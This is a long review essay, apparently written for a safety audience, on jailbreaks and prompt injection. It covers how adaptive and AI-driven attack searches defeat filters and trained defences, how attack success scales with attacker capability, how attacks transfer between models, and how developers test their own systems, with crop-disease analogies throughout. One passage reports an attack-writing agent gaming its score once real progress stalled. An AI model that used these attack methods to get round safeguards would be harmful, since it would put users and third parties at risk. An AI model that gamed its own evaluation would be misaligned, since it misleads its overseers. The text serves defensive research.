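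The main reason is that the study excluded attacks that adapt to their target. The researchers fixed every attack in advance, including any follow-up message, and nobody revised one after seeing a refusal. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks for later because searching against a live model is expensive, though they note these attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. According to the show notes for Gleave's interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

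Developers have released newer models since then. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that in November 2026 a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of breaking the chemical safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one break after about 49 attempts on Astra or about 12 on Neon. These rates don't contradict FAR.AI's zeros, because a single break is much less than a universal jailbreak.

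### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, studied the kind of attacker that FAR.AI left out. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 defences, adapting the attack to each one. Two were meant to stop jailbreaks and the other ten to stop prompt injection. Some added instructions to the model's prompt, some trained the model on known attacks, some put a filter around it, and some relied on a check hidden from attackers.

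The original evaluations mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but they used either a fixed list of known attacks or automated attacks that nobody had adjusted to the defence. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. For one defence, which trained a model on known attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

All the adaptive attacks follow the same loop: propose an attack, score the response, keep the best attempts and revise them. One version used an evolutionary algorithm with a language model in place of random mutation. The model read the earlier attempts and their results, then wrote the next variants.

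The table shows this version's results on a prompt-injection benchmark. PIGuard is a filter. MELON runs a task twice, once with the user's request and once with a harmless substitute, and raises an alarm if the AI system takes the same action both times.

| Model and added defence | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive attack | Median attempts to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
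|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini, none | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |
| GPT-5 Mini, MELON | 0% | 71% | 110 | 66% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, but the adaptive search succeeded in three quarters of cases. PIGuard did best against adaptive attacks, but it also stopped Gemini from completing almost half the ordinary tasks it could otherwise do. The medians leave out cases where the search failed, so they slightly understate the defences' strength.

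Knowing how the defence worked also helped. On another model, the search succeeded against the MELON defence 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

A fixed test like this resembles a trial in which breeders expose a new wheat variety only to rust strains they already have. *Sr31* would have passed such a trial for about 30 years. But it took a new strain to defeat *Sr31*, whereas these defences often failed within a hundred attempts.

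The gap in success rates between fixed and adaptive attacks doesn't measure intelligence alone, because the adaptive attacker also gets many more tries. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li kept the scenarios, models and scoring the same and varied only the number of rounds. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds to adapt. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, 15 rounds would give about 14% without any learning. Much of the increase could therefore come from repetition.

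Nasr and colleagues' comparison has the same problem, because it set a fixed template against a search that could make up to 800 attempts. Repetition could explain a good part of the rise from 2% to 96%, but probably not all of it. The median success took 37 attempts, and 37 independent tries at 2% would succeed only about 53% of the time. FAR.AI's comparison is cleaner in this respect, because it put random and expert attacks through the same tests.

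### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favors the humans because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of the search, and the search's results vary a lot from run to run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This suggests that a good human attacker was roughly level with automated search in 2025, and that a crowd was much better than either.

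The contest also shows that a low success rate per attempt can make a defence look stronger than it is. Against MELON, between 0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, but participants still produced 69 successful attacks.

### The objection about unlimited budgets

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a large amount of computing power. One objection is that few real attackers do, so a defence that fails against a large search might still stop most of the people who would try.

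The researchers answer that they were testing whether the defences work, not how hard they are to break. Security researchers normally give the attacker a large budget so that a test measures the defence rather than the attacker's limited resources. The researchers accept that a defence can legitimately depend on how much computing an attack requires, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computing power than anyone has, whereas a defence that fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips offers no comparable security.

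This is a good answer to claims of a near-zero attack success rate. It is less satisfying as an estimate of risk, because needing a day on a cluster would still put off a casual attacker. A better reply is that the paper's evolutionary search usually needed few attempts. Across the eight setups and four models tested, the median number of attempts to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

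More recently, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on AI agents that browse the web, allowing even fewer attempts, at most ten per page. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but that figure exaggerates what adaptation added, because most of the defences had barely slowed the fixed attacks either. Defences that had worked against fixed attacks show the effect of adaptation more clearly. On one type of agent, one detector held the success rate of fixed attacks to 16%, and adaptation raised it to 81%.

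Zhang and colleagues then retrained a different detector on their fixed attack pages, which cut the success of those attacks from about 90% to zero. But the retrained detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other.

The objection is stronger when the developer can see the attempts. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each blocked attempt has a 20% chance of getting the account banned. An account then lasts for five blocked attempts on average, so an attack that needs 58 attempts would use up about a dozen accounts. Replacing them is a nuisance, but Gleave considers account bans weak for now because resellers make them cheap to get around.

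The effort a jailbreak takes should affect how urgently a developer responds to it. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to grade jailbreaks partly by how easy they are to deploy. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. They object only to treating that as evidence of how filters perform against sophisticated ones.

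### New routes or faster search

Most of the evidence suggests that intelligence helps attackers find existing routes faster. FAR.AI's expert used the same techniques as the random search and did best in the same places. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their evolutionary search produced, though they describe this as an impression and not a systematic comparison.

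But an old strategy can still be new to a particular defence. A model trained to resist known attacks may fail to resist the same idea in different words, much as a plant's receptor may not recognise a familiar fungal protein after a small change. Some of the adaptive attacks were also tailored to the defence. Against one defence with a hidden check, the attack scored poorly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them to exploit details of how the check worked. Randomly recombining standard techniques would be much less likely to produce such an attack.

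The two main studies' results seem to conflict on whether a safeguard that survives unguided attacks will survive guided ones. In FAR.AI's tests, the two models that resisted random combinations also resisted the expert. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, defences that had looked nearly perfect failed against guided attacks. Part of the explanation is that FAR.AI's 1,000 varied combinations are a much harder test than a short list of old attacks. FAR.AI also tested commercial systems that their developers had strengthened for more than a year, whereas Nasr and colleagues mostly tested one defence at a time. In addition, FAR.AI's expert had no chance to learn from refusals.

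Gleave is now fairly optimistic about the best commercial systems, after a decade of mostly doubting that anyone could make AI models robust to attack. He told The Cognitive Revolution that defenders seem to have the advantage in stopping models from giving detailed help with harmful requests, because an attacker has to keep the model cooperating through a long answer without triggering any monitor. This is plausible, but adaptive attacks on complete commercial systems would test it much better than fixed attacks.

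Nasr and colleagues left out one group of defences because their attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In these "plan-then-execute" systems, an AI agent decides its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so nothing in that text can add a new action. A cleverer attacker can't find a route that doesn't exist, just as a larger rust epidemic can't produce an impossible mutation. But such a system can do only tasks it can plan in advance, which rules out many things people want agents to do.

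## Attack search carried out by AI systems

An AI system that runs its own attacks can learn from failure as an expert does, but it makes far fewer attempts than a pathogen. At one attempt per second, an attacker would need about 32 million years to match the 10¹⁵ spores in the earlier example, and at a tenth of a cent per attempt the search would cost a trillion dollars. An automated search can therefore do well only if its attempts are much better than random.

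AI can contribute to an attack in several ways:

- It can propose attempts, writing many variations without seeing how the target responds.
- It can adapt to the target, reading each response before it writes the next attempt.
- It can invent search algorithms, writing a program that then produces attacks by itself.

### Repetition and learning

Most comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks mix the effect of learning with that of repetition. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by giving the same AI attacker the same number of queries under two conditions. In one, the attacker made independent attempts, and in the other, it saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. Its goal was to make a model break a developer's instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN. The attacker succeeded more often when it could see its earlier results, and the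 advantage was clearest with many queries. Feedback therefore helps an attacker more than repetition alone, at least when the task is to break simple instructions.

The same OpenAI team then trained a specialised attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and several defending models improve against each other. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that in a prompt-injection test against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it could submit only one attack, and much better when it could first practise on the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it doesn't.

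GPT-Red can also practise on a stand-in for its target, as McKenzie and colleagues did by hand. OpenAI had it attack a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

AI attackers don't need special training to work alone. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave reasoning models a set of instructions and let them plan and carry out jailbreaks without further supervision. The success rate across all combinations of attacker and target was 97.14%, though this pooled figure may hide large differences between targets. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an automated technique that generates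 universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

An AI attacker can also switch techniques when one fails. *SoK* (2026) tested many attacks and defences on an AI agent built on a small model. One defence stopped three kinds of attack completely but let a fourth succeed 66% of the time. A developer who had tested only the first three would have thought the agent was safe. The highest success rate matters more than the average when an attacker can try every kind of attack.

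### Attackers that are weaker than their targets

Many attackers can't use the best models to search for attacks, because those models may refuse to help and their developers may notice the attempt. They can instead run a weaker model on their own computers. Whether that is good enough depends on how much less effective attacks become when the target model is more capable than the attacking model.

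Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested how attack success varies with model capability across more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the safety training from 22 attacking models so that none would refuse, then ran four existing attack methods against 29 targets. In each method, the attacker writes to the target in ordinary language, much as a human red-teamer would. The researchers used 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

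More capable models attacked more successfully, and their average success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores (rank correlation above 0.84). Success fell slowly as targets approached the strongest attacker's level, then quickly once they passed it.

Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their multiple-choice exam scores in social-science subjects, such as psychology, than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge, though the exam doesn't measure persuasion directly.

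The researchers also varied the model that graded each attempt and gave feedback to the attacker. With two fairly weak attackers, a better grader was better at picking the most promising attempt, but the attackers did no better across all 25 attempts. Perhaps a weak attacker can't make much use of good feedback.

### The scaling curve

To compare an attacker with a target, Panfilov and colleagues converted each exam score *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%, where scores bunch together. The capability gap *δ* is the attacker's logit minus the target's. For the typical target, the curve is

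logit(success rate) = 1.73*δ* − 0.79.

If the two models have equal scores, *δ* is zero and the predicted success rate is about 31%. The predicted rate reaches 50% only when the attacker scores somewhat higher than the target. The table applies the formula to a target that scores 85%.

| Attacker's exam score | Predicted share of harmful requests on which an attack works |
|---|---|
| 62% (about the best attacker in the study) | 5% |
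| 75% | 13% |
| 85% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |

The target is the same in every row. A system that is fairly safe from today's freely available models can become vulnerable when someone releases a better one, even if the system hasn't changed. Crop varieties have the same problem with new rust strains, but a strain takes years to spread across a continent, whereas anyone can download a new model the day it comes out. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model is released.

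The curve can understate the risk from weak attackers because it describes the typical target, and individual targets differ a lot. For gaps below −3.5, the formula predicts success on at most about 0.1% of requests, but the researchers report only that success never exceeded 20%. Even a low success rate might be enough for an attacker who needs just one answer.

The evidence that more capable attackers succeed more often is also stronger than the evidence that more capable targets resist better. The researchers could test different attackers against the same target, but they couldn't isolate the effect of a target's capability, because more capable targets usually also have newer safety training. For example, four early Llama models from Meta resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted, possibly because they had been trained so heavily to refuse that they sometimes rejected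 harmless requests too. Later Llama models followed the general trend.

Panfilov and colleagues also predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. They assumed a human would score 89.8% on the exam. By their formula, that person would succeed on about 11% of requests against a model that scored 95%. I put little weight on this forecast, because an exam score is a poor measure of how good someone is at jailbreaking, and people carry what they learn from one target to the next. FAR.AI's expert, working on newer models than any in the study, still produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini. The expert's failures on Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol fit the forecast, but strong safeguards explain them just as well.

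### Training a weak model to attack

The curve is based on the assumption that general ability is a good predictor of attacking ability. The researchers point out that this assumption would fail if someone could train a weak model to be a strong attacker. They were somewhat reassured that attackers trained against one target often did poorly against newer targets.

GPT-Red's results weaken that reassurance. OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5 and mixed in ordinary training to preserve its other skills, so its general ability was probably close to GPT-5.5's. On ten tests of stealing data from a coding agent, the two models did about equally well on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 stalled. Measuring the capability gap by exam scores would not have revealed this difference.

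The defenders an attacker trains against seem to affect the strategies it learns. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of strategies. With nine different defenders, the attacker learned to probe each one for its specific weaknesses, and an attack that worked on one often failed on the others.

Few attackers could copy GPT-Red, since its training took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. But *David vs. Goliath* (2026) shows that smaller training efforts can also turn ordinary open-weight models into effective attackers.

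### Agents that write attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) tested whether AI agents can improve the search method itself. The researchers gave an agent 33 published attack algorithms with their past results, and a program that scored new ones on a fixed computing budget. The agent read the results, wrote a new algorithm and tested it, usually repeating these steps about 100 times with little human involvement. Most of the experiments used Claude Opus 4.6.

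The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a public OpenAI model that developers can use as an input or output filter. The best existing algorithm got 47.5% of 40 dangerous requests past it. The best algorithms from two separate runs of the agent got 75% and 80% past it. The researchers chose each run's best algorithm by its score on these same 40 requests, which probably inflates both figures somewhat. But the gap over existing methods is wide enough that most of the improvement is likely real.

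The existing algorithms did better than the agent's on the single request used for practice, but worse on new requests because they had fitted that one example too closely.

In another experiment, the agent developed algorithms on three unrelated models, using random strings of text as practice targets. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best ones succeeded every time, while the best existing algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning.

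The tuning results allow a comparison between judgement and the number of attempts. A standard optimisation program made 100 attempts to improve the settings of each of 25 existing algorithms, 2,500 in all. The agent beat the best of those results by its sixth experiment. The comparison doesn't isolate judgement, because the program could change only an algorithm's settings, while the agent could redesign the algorithm. It is still relevant, because the ability to redesign things is much of what makes a planner dangerous.

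These algorithms need access to the target's weights, so an attacker can't aim them directly at a model that runs only on a company's servers. The algorithm carried over to Meta-SecAlign, but the researchers still had to run it on that model to produce working attacks. The main model can also refuse a prompt that gets past a filter. The results matter most for developers who protect a private model with a public filter, because attackers can download the filter and run the search on their own machines.

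Attackers may not need a leading company's model to do this either. Kimi K2.6, a model with public weights, wrote algorithms about as good as those from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 did worse, and GLM-5.1 failed to beat the best tuned algorithm.

### Recombination and invention

*Claudini* traced the origin of each new algorithm and found that most of the progress came from combining parts of published algorithms and adjusting their settings. In one run of 124 versions, at least 87 changed only the settings of an earlier design. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stuck search moving again, and the paper found no fundamentally new kind of algorithm.

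The agents also depended heavily on the library. The researchers scored each algorithm by its loss, which measures how far it is from forcing the desired output. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 when it started with all 33 algorithms. When it started with only one, it reached 2.12, even though it could use the internet and found another published method there. GPT-5.5 reached 1.06 with the full library and 6.03 with a single algorithm.

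An agent that can produce a better attack by recombining parts of a large library, without any new idea, closely resembles a pathogen population that overcomes resistance by recombining variation it already has. For example, a rust fungus with many virulence genes in circulation can produce a dangerous strain even if no new mutation occurs. In both cases, the existing parts limit what recombination can produce.

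But the agent can combine designs more freely than rust strains can exchange genes, because two strains must both survive and meet. The best algorithm in the long run came from merging two earlier designs, with losses of 0.54 and 9.11. Selection on results alone would probably have discarded the second design before it could contribute, though it may have performed better on the other models the agent was practising on.

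The agents' judgement also had limits. In one run, after about 95 versions, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game its score, for example by searching for random starting points that happened to score well. Its results improved greatly on practice requests but not on new ones.

*Claudini* argues that these results are a lower bound on what research agents can do, because the set-up made them run a full attack to test even a small idea. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a better set-up would produce more invention. The difference between inventing methods and combining existing ones may not matter much to a defender, since an algorithm that simply combined two published methods raised the success rate from 47.5% to 75%. The algorithm that reached 80% also used a method the agent had proposed for escaping dead ends.

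### AI-designed viruses and resistant bacteria

In a related experiment, King and colleagues had an AI model write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria, similar to the genome of a natural virus called ΦX174. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) reports that 16 of the 285 designs tested worked. Within one to five rounds of growth, a mixture of the designed viruses overcame three strains of *E. coli* that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, while ΦX174 alone failed. The version published in *Science* in 2026 reports two resistant strains rather than three, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*.

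The viruses that overcame the resistance combined segments from two or three of the AI model's designs. Plenty of Room's *Is the age of generative biology here?* notes that they also had a few new mutations in the proteins that interact with the bacteria. The model therefore supplied most of the genetic material, while recombination, mutation and selection during the experiment produced the successful combinations. A mixture of natural viruses related to ΦX174 didn't consistently overcome the resistance, which suggests that the variety of the designs helped.

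The designs are also an exception to the product rule. They differed from their closest natural relatives by 67 to 392 mutations. If one random mutation in 20 were fatal and the effects were independent, only about two in a billion genomes with 392 random mutations would work. The model could generate hundreds of changes that worked together because it had learned from natural genomes which combinations are likely to be viable.

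In *Claudini*, an AI agent combined parts that had mostly come from people, while in the virus experiment evolution combined parts that an AI model had supplied. Neither experiment needed a single brilliant new solution, so a developer shouldn't assume that attackers will need one.

### Automated testing by defenders

Developers can run the same kinds of search on their own systems and fix the weaknesses they find. OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and it keeps GPT-Red internal so that attackers can't use it.

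This made GPT-5.6 much harder to attack with prompt injections. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 resisted it 95.9% of the time. OpenAI reports that on its hardest prompt injection test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier. The company found that general ability did not decline and that the model did not refuse legitimate requests more often.

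A model might do well on such tests just by memorising the attacks it trained on. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and testing it on the stronger half. They also excluded some kinds of task from the training, including all agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of the attacks in these tests. The training therefore carries over to new attacks, but far from completely.

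OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a different result for jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its other safeguards, resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5 did. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks of this kind. The most likely explanation is that automated testing helps most against the attacks it concentrates on. Similarly, a wheat breeder who tests new lines only against stem rust can't expect them to resist stripe rust.

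OpenAI separately searched for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on A100 chips. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million. The search used several hundred times as much computing as McKenzie and colleagues' strongest staged attack, even if each of their newer H100 chips counts as three A100s. OpenAI says it will continue automated testing for as long as the model is in use, so it can find some weaknesses that appear only after release.

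### Who gains more

Suppose an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to find a weakness. If the developer's own search finds and fixes 90% of the weaknesses that the attacker's search would find, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts. But if better automation cuts the cost of each attempt to a tenth, finding a weakness costs the attacker the same as before. The developer gains only if the number of attempts needed grows faster than the cost per attempt falls. OpenAI's sixfold improvement in four months would therefore be cancelled out if the cost per attempt fell to a sixth over the same period.

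The developer has some large advantages over attackers. It can test a model before anyone else has access to it, inspect its internals and make millions of queries without getting banned. It can also use one discovered attack to train the model to resist many similar ones.

The attacker, however, needs only one weakness that the developer missed. The 90% in the example is also optimistic if the two searches try different techniques. A developer could fix everything GPT-Red finds and still be vulnerable to a technique it never tries. Panfilov and colleagues cite an earlier study by Howe and colleagues, which concluded that attackers gain more from extra computing than defenders gain from training on attacks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that an attack that works on one model tends to work on others with a shared structure, so attackers can reuse the results of one search against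 many models.

Poor tests can also make a developer think it is ahead of attackers when it isn't. In November 2026, AISI published a case study of how the choice of attack strategy in an evaluation can undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. An automated attacker that is bad at evading a monitor will make the monitor look reliable, however many times the attacker tries.

My guess is that automation currently favours large developers on the systems they host, provided they test for the right attacks and fix weaknesses quickly. It probably favours attackers on publicly downloadable models, because developers can't repair copies people already have. OpenAI makes a similar judgement about ordinary software. Its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, but the company warns that this advantage for defenders may shrink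 as models get better at attacking.

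## Diversity, rotation and the attacker who can choose a target

Farmers and breeders can also decide where and when to grow each resistance gene. With two major genes, they have four main options:

- In a pyramid, every resistant plant carries both genes.
- In a mixture, farmers sow two varieties in the same field, each with one of the genes.
- In a mosaic, they grow those two varieties in different fields.
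- In a rotation, they grow one variety for a few seasons and then switch to the other.

A pyramid protects a crop mainly because few strains can overcome both genes. With the other three strategies, a strain needs only one mutation to infect some of the resistant plants, so farmers have to rely on that strain doing badly elsewhere.

In a mixture, many of a strain's spores land on plants it can't infect. Suppose a rust pustule would produce eight new ones in a field where the strain can infect every plant. If the strain can infect only half the plants, the pustule produces about four. In a mixture of eight varieties, each with a different gene, the strain would barely replace itself. A mosaic dilutes spores in the same way but less strongly, because most spores land near the plant they came from.

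A strain could escape this dilution by becoming virulent to every gene, but the fitness costs can outweigh the benefit. *Effects of pathogen reproduction system on the evolutionary and epidemiological control* (Zaffaroni, Rimbaud and colleagues, 2023) models a cost for each virulence that a strain doesn't need on the plant it is infecting. If the cost is 50%, a strain that can overcome two resistance genes infects a variety with one of them only half as well as a specialist does, and a variety with neither only a quarter as well as a strain that has no virulence to either gene. Specialists therefore tend to outcompete generalists in mixtures and mosaics. *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* gives a real example from China, where farmers have grown mosaics of traditional rice varieties for about a century and the rice blast fungus has specialised on the local ones.

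Rotating crop varieties takes away the adapted strain's host. Few spores survive from one season to the next anyway, and those of a specialist strain then land on a variety they can't infect.

### Which strategy works best

Bourguet and other members of the REX Consortium, a group that studies how pests and pathogens adapt to control measures, reviewed the evidence in 2016. They counted mixtures as a kind of mosaic. They also added sequential release, a strategy in which farmers rely on one resistance gene until it stops working and then replace it. Some plant pathologists call this "Plug-Plant-Pray". Wheat growers did much the same when they turned to *Sr24* and *Sr36* after Ug99 overcame *Sr31*.

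The consortium expected pyramids to last longest, followed by mosaics and rotations about equally, with sequential release last. This ranking came from research on pesticides and depends on how likely a pathogen and its offspring are to encounter several different defences. Such encounters are certain in a pyramid and rare under sequential release.

Direct evidence from crops is limited. Most experiments lasted only one or a few seasons and measured disease levels rather than how long the resistance genes stayed effective. Many also compared a combination of genes with a single gene, but a gene will last longer in a mixture because it covers less land. Mundt pointed out that a more useful comparison is between using several genes together and using them one after another.

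One three-year experiment compared several strategies for using two genes that protect pepper from root-knot nematodes. According to *Pyramiding, alternating or mixing*, the pyramid did best, followed by alternation, the mixture and finally a single gene used continuously. The pyramided plants also trapped nematodes, cutting their numbers in the soil by up to 90%.

A pyramid can be the most durable option without being the least risky. The consortium defined risk as the probability of breakdown multiplied by its economic cost. If a strain overcomes a pyramid, farmers lose the protection of all the pyramid's genes at once and may have no others in reserve.

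*Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* is the most thorough comparison. It reports 180,000 simulations of rust epidemics over 48 years in about 150 fields, run with the program landsepi. Each of two genes gave complete immunity until the fungus acquired the matching mutation. When that mutation had a probability of one in ten million, the fungus never overcame the pyramid. When the probability was one in 10,000, the fungus overcame both genes within the first season in almost all the mosaics, mixtures and rotations. At that same probability, 30% of the pyramids lasted all 48 years.

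The pyramids were no longer ahead when strategies were compared by how often a "superpathogen" able to overcome both genes became established. The first column of figures in the table shows how often this happened with the high mutation probability and a fitness cost of 75%. The second shows the greatest reduction in disease that Zaffaroni and colleagues found when they simulated grapevine downy mildew with the same program at the low mutation probability.

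| Strategy | Rust simulations with a superpathogen | Greatest reduction in downy mildew |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid | 49% | 85% |
| Rotation | 41% | 50% |
| Mosaic | 11% | 22% |
| Mixture | 9% | 32% |

The superpathogen did well against pyramids because a pyramided variety is the only one on which both its virulences are useful. In a mosaic or mixture, it had to compete with specialists that carried only one virulence each and so lost less fitness. But between them, those specialists had already overcome both genes, so a farmer with a mosaic was not necessarily better off.

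No strategy was best in every respect. Mosaics, mixtures, rotations and pyramids gave similar protection while the resistance genes still worked, but rotation limited disease best once every gene had failed. Growing resistant varieties close together made the genes last longer but protected neighbouring susceptible fields less. *Mosaics, mixtures, rotations or pyramiding* suggests rotating different pyramids of genes that still work. For potatoes, *Adaptation of Globodera pallida to Individual Components Compromises the Durability* warns against growing the parts of a pyramid separately first, because the nematode can adapt to them one at a time.

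In the downy mildew simulations, pyramids reduced disease by up to 85% whatever the fitness cost of virulence, but mosaics, mixtures and rotations had almost no effect over 50 years when virulence had no fitness cost. This is the most important result for AI because keeping a jailbreak in a file takes an attacker almost no effort.

### Random and choosing attackers

A person refused by one AI system can easily try another, whereas a spore carried by the wind can't choose where it lands. Suppose four companies offer equally capable systems. Three let through 1% of attempts to get dangerous help, and the fourth lets through 40%. The table shows the chance of success for attackers who choose their targets in different ways, assuming that attempts are independent.

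| What the companies do | One attempt on a random system | One attempt on the weakest system | One attempt on each system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.75% | 40% | 41.8% |
| Make the three strong systems perfect | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Bring the weak system up to the others' standard | 1% | 1% | 3.9% |

The strong systems cut the chance of success by almost three quarters for an attacker who chooses at random, but even perfect ones would make no difference to an attacker who knows which system is weakest. An attacker who doesn't know can find out in four attempts by trying each system.

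This example is invented, but the differences between real systems are also large. By FAR.AI's estimates, finding a universal jailbreak outside biology would probably cost over 20 times as much on Claude or GPT as on Grok or Gemini. FAR.AI publishes its comparison, so an attacker wouldn't have to search for the weaker systems.

A grower who plants a resistant variety at least protects that field. The victims of a misused AI system usually didn't choose it, so they aren't protected when most people use a safer one. A mosaic of strong and weak safeguards may therefore protect no one if every system could give the same dangerous help.

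That condition doesn't always hold. The system with the weakest safeguards may also be the least capable, so that a successful jailbreak produces only vague or wrong answers. An attacker who needs help that only the best models can give has fewer targets to choose from. The safeguards on those models then matter a great deal, even if dozens of less capable models have none.

### When diversity limits the damage

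The case for diversity is stronger when harm grows with the number of systems affected. Suppose a new attack has a 1% chance of working on any given system. If four companies use the same system, the attack has a 1% chance of defeating all four. If they use four systems with completely independent weaknesses, it has a 3.9% chance of defeating at least one, but only a one in 100 million chance of defeating them all.

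On average, the attack defeats 0.04 systems in both cases. Diversity changes only whether the systems fail together. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, as it might be with instructions for a biological weapon, four different systems are almost four times as dangerous as four identical ones. If the danger is a prompt injection that makes thousands of companies' AI agents leak data on the same day, different systems are much safer.

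Computer scientists have debated the same question about ordinary software. In *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley compared identical computers to a population without genetic variation. They proposed randomly varying small details of each copy of a program, such as how it arranges data in memory, so that an attack written for one copy would fail on others. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer and colleagues argued that Microsoft's dominance had created a "monoculture" in which a single flaw could disable a large share of the world's computers.

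The worms of that period, programs that copied themselves from one computer to the next, often targeted random addresses, so the comparison with spores was good. Every computer that a worm couldn't infect slowed its spread. The comparison is much weaker for an attacker who wants to break into one particular bank, because variety among other companies' computers doesn't protect that bank.

Birman and Schneider, in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), objected that many attacks exploit badly configured computers rather than flaws shared by every copy of a system. A single familiar system is easier to configure correctly, so diversity can make these attacks more likely. They preferred a common system whose copies vary automatically. The same objection applies to AI safeguards, because a company that maintains four different filters has less time to test each one.

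### How far attacks transfer between models

The calculation above assumed that the models' weaknesses were independent. Real models share much of their training data and many design choices, so an attack that works on one may also work on another.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on each model and compared the results for every pair of models. They also measured how similarly each pair represents harmless prompts, by checking how far the two models agree on which prompts are most alike. Pairs with very similar representations were always jailbroken by much the same prompts. Less similar pairs varied, and some also shared many weaknesses.

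An attacker can also train a model to resemble the target. Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests, and attacks developed on the imitator then worked better on the original. So even if a company uses an unusual model, attackers may be able to build a similar one to practise on, using only the model's public answers.

Models trained on the same data can have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested what would happen if a developer trained the same model again. They used 25 sets of training data. For each set, they took three base models that differed only in the random settings of pretraining, the first and longest training stage. They then made two models from each base model, using the same safety training examples in a different order, for a total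 of 150 models. They collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

| What differed between two models | Correlation between the prompts that broke them | Share of highly reliable jailbreaks that stayed highly reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the safety training | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining run as well | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Training data as well | 0.779 | 58.7% |

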